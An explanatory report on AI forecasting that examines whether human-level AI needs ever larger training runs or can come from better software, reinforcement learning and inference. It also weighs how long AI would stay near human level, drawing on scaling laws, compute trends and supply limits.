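# Does human-level AI need ever larger training runs, and how long would AI stay near human level?

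## What do "human level" and "a larger training run" mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do most human mental work about as well as people can. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build it. Forecasters of when they might succeed, and what would follow, disagree over two linked questions. The first is whether AI can reach and pass human level only if developers keep enlarging the computations that produce it, or whether better software, further training of existing models and more computation at the time of use would be enough. The second is how long AI, which already outperforms people at some tasks and trails them at others, would stay roughly level with them overall before surpassing them.

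### How developers make a model, and what it costs

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An automatic procedure sets the parameters by adjusting them a little at a time so that the network does better on a large body of examples. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run.

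The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the stages differ. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, and takes less computation but a lot of human labour. Developers may train the model further on selected examples from one field, or they may use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. When people then use the model, a stage called inference, its parameters usually stay fixed, but every answer takes computation. A "reasoning" model uses more because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements came increasingly from post-training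 and inference, although larger pretraining runs still helped.

The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak speed of one common chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of it. At 30%, a cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 39 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $19 million at $2 per chip-hour. In this field, a "larger" run usually means one that is many times larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation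 of GPT, except GPT-5.

The run that produces a released model is also a small part of what its developer spends on computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2024 compute budget was about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. Denain and Wu calculate that only 9.6% of the research and development money paid for the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars and measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Even so, more compute doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed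 to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but we can't infer the size of its largest run from that total.

A developer can also increase total training compute tenfold without increasing pretraining tenfold, because some of the added compute can go to RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. Leading models are far larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

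### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress means that better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score and a new method needs 10²⁵. Software progress is then a factor of 3, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured against the old method. If the developer also makes the run four times larger, the combined gain in effective compute is a factor of 12.

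These factors multiply, so their combined effect grows quickly over several years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combines a 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold gain in efficiency, for a total increase of 7.5 million-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives more recent rates of about 4× per year for growth in the largest runs over the past decade and 3× per year for software gains, with some estimates of the latter as high as 6×. It also gives a rounded figure of 10× per year for effective compute as a whole, from cheaper hardware (1.5×), higher spending (2.5×) and better software (3×). The 10× figure describes all the computation available to the field, not the growth rate of any single run.

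Effective compute is hard to measure because it depends on the chosen measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) identifies post-training as particularly difficult to account for, since a comparatively small amount of extra compute there can greatly increase effective compute on some tests. The choice of target score matters too. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that software progress doubled effective compute about every nine months, and argues that an earlier method understated progress because it used a low target score.

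The compute a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run, which affects whether software can replace larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For example, an innovation might halve the compute needed for a run that used to take 10²⁰ FLOP, but cut it tenfold for a run that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP. Such an innovation is scale-dependent, and a developer confined to small runs would get only a fraction of its benefit. If innovations are scale-dependent in this way, some of what looks like software progress exists only because runs grew.

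### Level with which humans?

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) raises the objection that "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual label for AI with broad abilities at about human level, have specified these in several incompatible ways.

Genewein and colleagues use the lowest common standard, under which AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A 2019 survey of researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead required machines to beat the median person paid to do a task, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is a much harder test, since the median human cannot draft a contract or read an X-ray. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, describes a still higher standard,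 where AI must equal or exceed the top professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

Other forecasters set the threshold at AI that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, because such a system might speed up the development of its successors. An AI could meet this standard and fail the others, or the reverse. It might replace AI researchers but still be a poor lawyer, or do most professional work competently but still lack the skills of a good researcher.

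The choice of definition can move the expected date by years, and sometimes by decades. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047. For "full automation of labor", Sarma and colleagues report, the same survey produced a median of 2116, 69 years later. This gap is hard to defend, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. Part of the gap therefore comes from the wording of the questions, which should lower confidence in either date. In early 2026, the forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was about 2033, using a definition that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many. Different people made that forecast in a different year,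 so the definition again accounts for only part of the difference.

A middle standard works best for the question of duration. Below, "human level" means the ability to do most cognitive work about as well as a competent professional in each field, except where a forecaster uses another definition. For a single task, the human range runs from a human beginner to the best human. The crossing time is how long AI takes to move from one stated point in that range to another, or to surpass the best human.

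The interval ends at superintelligence, which here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Measuring from their median human to their superintelligence therefore gives a longer interval than measuring from a competent professional to the first system that beats the best experts, even if AI improves at the same rate.

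### Better thinking, greater speed, more copies

AI can exceed people without thinking better than they do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A system can think better than humans, and so do intellectual work that they cannot do in practice. It can think as a human does but much faster, or it can consist of many smaller intellects that work together.

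An operator can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and run the copies on faster chips. Suppose a model programs as well as a competent professional but ten times as fast, and its owner has enough inference compute to run 100,000 copies. Together, the copies do a million programmer-years of work in a calendar year. No copy is a better programmer than the professional, but no software company employs a workforce anywhere near that size. A fixed budget also buys more copies over time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold per year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

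How much those copies would achieve depends on the work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet: a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Some work also depends on outside processes that more minds can't speed up. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, applies this to AI research, where computing hardware limits how fast anyone can run experiments. Its author guesses that tirelessness, copying and faster communication might make AIs several times more productive than equally intelligent people, a much smaller advantage than the number of copies suggests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives copying more weight, suggesting that self-replication alone may be enough for an AI that merely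 imitates humans to exceed human capabilities.

An AI could think as well as a person while working faster and in greater numbers than any existing organisation. Whether it still counts as "near human level" depends on what the forecaster is measuring, and a forecast of how long AI will stay near that level is hard to check unless the forecaster specifies the measure.

### How the two questions connect

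If each improvement in AI requires a much larger training run, AI cannot for long improve faster than companies can build data centres, fit them with chips and supply them with power. If better software is enough, that limit no longer applies. To show how much this matters, the table below gives the time that a hundredfold gain in effective compute, the traditional step between GPT generations, would take at different growth rates. The first three rows use growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, and the last is hypothetical.

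| Growth of the largest run, per year | Software gain, per year | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | none | 3.3 years |
| 4× | 3× | 1.9 years |
| none | 3× | 4.2 years |
| none | 30× | 1.4 years |

Even if software progress alone could produce human-level AI, it might be slow. At 3× per year, it would take more than twice as long as software progress and larger training runs together. The rapid scenarios depend on software progress accelerating well beyond that rate, and people who expect this usually argue that AI systems would take over the research.

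Whether AI needs larger runs doesn't settle how long it would stay near human level. Larger runs might be necessary and the stay might still be short, if the human range is narrow compared with what one larger run adds. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, makes a similar argument. It says that human intelligence may occupy a small window in the range of possible intelligence, and that in chess and Go only years separated programs that matched the best players from programs far beyond them. Not every larger run would have to wait for construction, either. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could have made its final runs roughly ten times larger for a year by giving up all its other research computing, but it would have lost the experiments it uses to decide what to train. Conversely, better software might be enough, and progress might still be slow because good ideas become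 harder to find or because testing them ties up the same scarce chips.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish researchers who expect current methods to reach AGI with more scale and incremental improvements from those who think these methods lack something essential that scale will not supply, such as a model of how the world works. Researchers also disagree, along different lines, about how long AI would stay near human level. Some expect AI to speed up its own development slightly at first, then modestly, then greatly, over years in which outsiders can watch it happen. Others think automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a single company. A third group expects hardware, data or diminishing returns to slow progress, so that a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate research and development and superintelligence.

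## Why have larger training runs produced more capable AI?

The case for ever larger training runs starts from experiments in which larger runs made language models better at predicting text. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers score its predictions by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. As training runs grow, the loss falls along a curve so regular that developers can estimate a large run's loss before paying for the run.

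### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whether the model was small or large, and each tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. Developers could therefore dependably get a better model by making it bigger and training it on more data.

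The computation needed to train a model grows with both its number of parameters and the amount of training data. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N. Training therefore uses about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues favoured a larger model, recommending that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Other developers followed, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

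Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They trace the disagreement partly to a training setting. Developers adjust the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts during a run, following a schedule that works best if it ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This distorted their comparison between size and data. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

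Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, as well as a model with 530 billion parameters. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

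### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. Only the last two terms, together called the reducible loss, shrink with more compute.

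For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163, so the reducible loss is 0.247. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The second term then falls to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, which lowers the reducible loss by 29%, to 0.175. With the formula's best split between N and D, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. Repeating the step gives the following.

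| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 0.036 |

The last step adds a hundred times as much compute as the first but brings half as much gain. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. A developer that adds the same amount of compute every year will soon see almost no improvement, and has to multiply its compute to keep improving its models.

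The constants are less certain than the general pattern. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published formula doesn't fit it adequately. Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods also give different results. For a model with a trillion parameters, one method puts the right amount of data at 26.5 trillion tokens, while the formula puts it at 94.1 trillion. The 30% figure is therefore approximate. The broader finding, that earlier models had too many parameters for their data, has held up better, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that reproduced it. Developers now often depart from the recipe on purpose. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. This is a poor way to minimise loss on a fixed training budget, but a small model is much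 cheaper to run after training.

### From loss to capability

A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model better at tasks people want done. In the table, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from about 14% to 17%, and the maximum is 18.5%. We can't work out from the formula which of these percentages corresponds to a competent lawyer or programmer, so we can't use it to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need.

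The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assume that the model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between them, with 50% where the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the method can put a weak old model and a strong new one on one scale, even if no single benchmark suits both. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models, they found that capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although the method doesn't assume any such relation. This means that multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points, whatever the starting level.

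*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so at that slope tenfold compute adds about 15 points. That is close to the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8. It would also equal about a year of recent progress, since the best ECI score has risen by 14 points per year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold per year, that growth would supply 9 to 10.5 of those 14 points, which would make it the main cause of progress.

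This slope is probably too high because it comes from comparing models of different ages. Larger models tend to be newer and have better software, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from software. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. In three families of Llama models, ten times as much compute added an average of 0.39 units on their scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units per year over the whole period and by 0.69 units per year since April 2024. If 0.69 units correspond to the ECI's 14 points, ten times as much compute adds about 8 points, and compute growth of four to five times per year explains little more than a third of recent progress.

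This estimate is shaky too, because each Llama family had only four models and the steepest slope was well over one and a half times the shallowest. But Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points per year, which also suggests that a slope of 6.5 is too high. If their training runs grew at the usual rate, that slope would have produced at least 9 points per year from extra compute, before any gains from better software.

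Even on the lower estimate, compute has a large effect. Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By that relation, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about four times longer.

### How fast have the largest runs grown?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Over the whole period, this is a roughly 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably used between 1 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compute grew 25-fold in the 28 months between the two releases,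 or about fourfold per year.

Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce, because the companies mostly stopped publishing it. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It inferred about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 from the model's likely place among its rivals, and labels that figure "Speculative". At fivefold growth per year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Informal guesses for the largest 2026 models are about half that, and outsiders have no good way to check them.

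The total compute that companies control is better documented. OpenAI's total rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the largest run doesn't have to grow with the total, and OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The claim that the largest runs are still growing fivefold per year is therefore partly an extrapolation. Modest errors in compute estimates matter little for forecasting capabilities. Even at the steep slope, a twofold error in a model's estimated compute shifts its expected ECI score by 4.5 points, or about four months of recent progress.

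### What could stop the growth?

Developers have enlarged their training runs by using more chips, using better chips, and training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Training length will probably stop growing before the number or quality of chips does.

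A long training run commits the developer to the chips and methods available when it began. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date, and that chips and software together improve at a continuous rate g per year. If the run starts T years before the release, its effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), because a longer run has more time but uses older technology. This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's estimates of 3× per year for software and 1.35× for hardware give g = ln(4.05), or about 1.4, and a best length of 8.6 months. On current trends, the leading runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

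Once training runs stop getting longer, the computation they use grows about 3.6-fold per year instead of fivefold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reaches almost the same number another way, by multiplying annual growth in spending (2.6×) by annual growth in computation per dollar (1.35×). It adds that faster software progress should make runs shorter, because a developer partway through a long run misses more improvements. At sixfold software progress per year, the formula above gives a best run length of under six months.

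Chip and electricity supplies still allow somewhat larger training runs. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 30% utilisation, it could complete a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 20 times the size of Grok 4's, in 8.6 months. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. An equally long run started there then would end around September 2028 and use about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest run kept growing at its historical rate of four to five times per year, it would reach between 4 and 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by that date. To stay on trend, a developer would have to spread one run across several sites, which Epoch AI treats as an option.

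Such sites need a lot of power, but so far companies have found it. OpenAI used data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Builders can complete a gigawatt site in about two years. Cunningham and colleagues point to local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, while the industry now invests nearly $1 trillion per year.

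The supply of chips is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold per year, down from about sixfold in 2023. According to a May 2025 guess in the Redwood Research essay, AI chips took up about 15% of the world's relevant chip-making capacity. Fewer than three doublings from that share would use all of it, and further growth would depend on new factories.

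Leading companies have so far been able to grow their compute faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of current world output. According to the essay, this is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

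Epoch AI is more optimistic in *Trends in AI* and expects the growth in training compute, power and cost to continue through 2030. The two views are partly compatible, since a company whose total compute grows more slowly can still enlarge its largest run for a while by taking compute from experiments. AI could also keep improving if growth slowed, because even with flat investment, companies would add chips each year and the chips would get better.

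Data may be a harder problem because developers can't buy it as easily. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, each tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much text, and a model with 10 trillion parameters would need nearly 300 trillion tokens even on their lower estimate. They checked their results only for models trained about once on most of their text, so the results may not hold when developers repeat text to make up a shortfall. The Redwood Research essay describes reports that companies had found larger pretraining runs disappointing, usually because they lacked enough text of reasonable quality. According to the essay, the public evidence is equally consistent with more pretraining on good text no longer helping much.

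Companies have responded by putting more compute into RL. RL needs tasks that a model can practise and be scored on, and these are scarce, so developers are working to produce more. But Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. The best public evidence that scale improves capability therefore comes from pretraining, and we know much less about what a tenfold increase in RL would bring.

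### Has scale merely worked, or is it necessary?

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer changes the size of a training run but keeps the method the same. A better method can change the law's constants. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a method that reduced the constants 406.4 and 410.7 by 30% each would lower the reducible loss by the same amount as using ten times the compute.

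Chinchilla is itself an example of a better method, since it outperformed Gopher with the same compute budget by dividing it differently between parameters and data. According to the formula, no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla, however many parameters it had, because the data term alone would be 0.251, slightly more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

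It is hard to tell how much of AI's past progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, because runs grew while methods improved. Some of the clearest evidence comes from cases where a developer had more scale than its rivals but perhaps not better software. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had found. The Redwood Research essay makes a similar observation about Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. The essay also estimated in 2025 that a model trained with the latest methods, but only as much compute as GPT-4, wouldn't be much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. These are informal judgements, and GPT-4.5 is a poor test of scale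 because OpenAI probably gave it little effective reinforcement learning.

In an older example, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how well models would write computer programs if developers spent more on computing. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, CSET estimated, and even a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. Users had already exceeded 90% by finding better ways to apply existing models.

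Larger runs reliably help, so this evidence doesn't show that developers can do without scale. In each Llama family that Ho and colleagues studied, more compute produced a more capable model, and a company with a better method can usually improve its results further with a larger run. Companies also discover methods by running experiments on the same growing stock of chips they use for training, and some innovations give their full benefit only in large runs. But the run size needed for a given level of capability has kept changing, so the record doesn't show that reaching that level requires a run of a particular size.

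The amount of compute needed depends heavily on the slope, which is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI is 30 ECI points above today's best model. If tenfold compute adds 15 points, a developer could gain those 30 points with unchanged methods by making the training run 100 times larger, which would take under four years at 3.5-fold growth per year. If tenfold compute adds only 8 points, the run would have to be more than 5,000 times larger, which would take about seven years at the same rate. Limits on money and chips are likely to slow growth well before then, so better software would have to provide much of the gain.

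## Can AI improve without a new, larger training run?

An AI system can still get much better after the pretraining run for its underlying model ends. The developer can train the model further, let it reason for longer, connect it to other software or use its answers to train a different model. All of these take computation, though some take very little compared with pretraining.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the gains. For each technique, they estimated how many times more training compute the unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests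 of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
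| Writing out reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| A program that directs several copies of the model | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single one. Most of the gains were narrow. Training a model on human examples and preferences was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with almost everything. Several techniques worked only in models that were already large. Nobody knew how much the techniques would help in combination, or whether the gains would hold as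 training runs grew.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Since late 2024, RL has become the most important of these methods. It works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. In one set of experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 8 billion parameters about 53,000 maths problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the training procedure compared each solution's score with the average of the 16. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so a right solution is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. If the 16 solutions are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.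 A developer therefore needs problems the model solves only some of the time, and has to find harder ones as the model improves.

Across more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that the share of new problems the model solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve as RL compute, C, increased:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B were 1, a developer who used ten times C_mid would get 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase would add only 8 percentage points. The curve predicted the results of larger runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half closely followed the prediction.

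The ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra compute could have done this with the old method. The ceiling also depended on the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the same experiments, reports that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer with a stronger pretrained model gets more out of the same amount of RL, so RL does not fully substitute for pretraining.

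Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new methods or just makes it more likely to use methods it already has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL on mathematics. Most often, the trained model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that RL had led it to use a narrower range of methods. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, RL raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

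Cheng and colleagues also compared the approaches the models used in their solutions to 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. This is weak evidence of new skills, since the original model might still use that approach if it made a thousand attempts.

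Even if RL only makes a model more reliable, that can amount to a new capability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is 61%.

A bigger doubt is whether the gains extend to work that is hard to check. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, on the same maths problems, the models' scores on many other subjects moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much. Human level, as defined above, covers most cognitive work, including a lot that can't be marked by a program.

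### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

The best-known case of progress without a larger training run is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have required a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding and search.

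Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New RL methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, even though post-training used far less. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. The estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

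OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model enough RL for its total training compute to match GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments. Larger models take longer to run through each RL task, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

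Pretraining still brought the expected gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pretraining should have improved GPT-4. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least that much. But RL brought similar gains for much less money.

Developers could scale up RL with little extra compute because they had done so little of it. Tripling post-training adds only 2% to total training compute when post-training is 1% of the total, but doubles the total when it is half. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected that within a year or so developers would no longer be able to scale up RL with so little extra compute, and that GPT-6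 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

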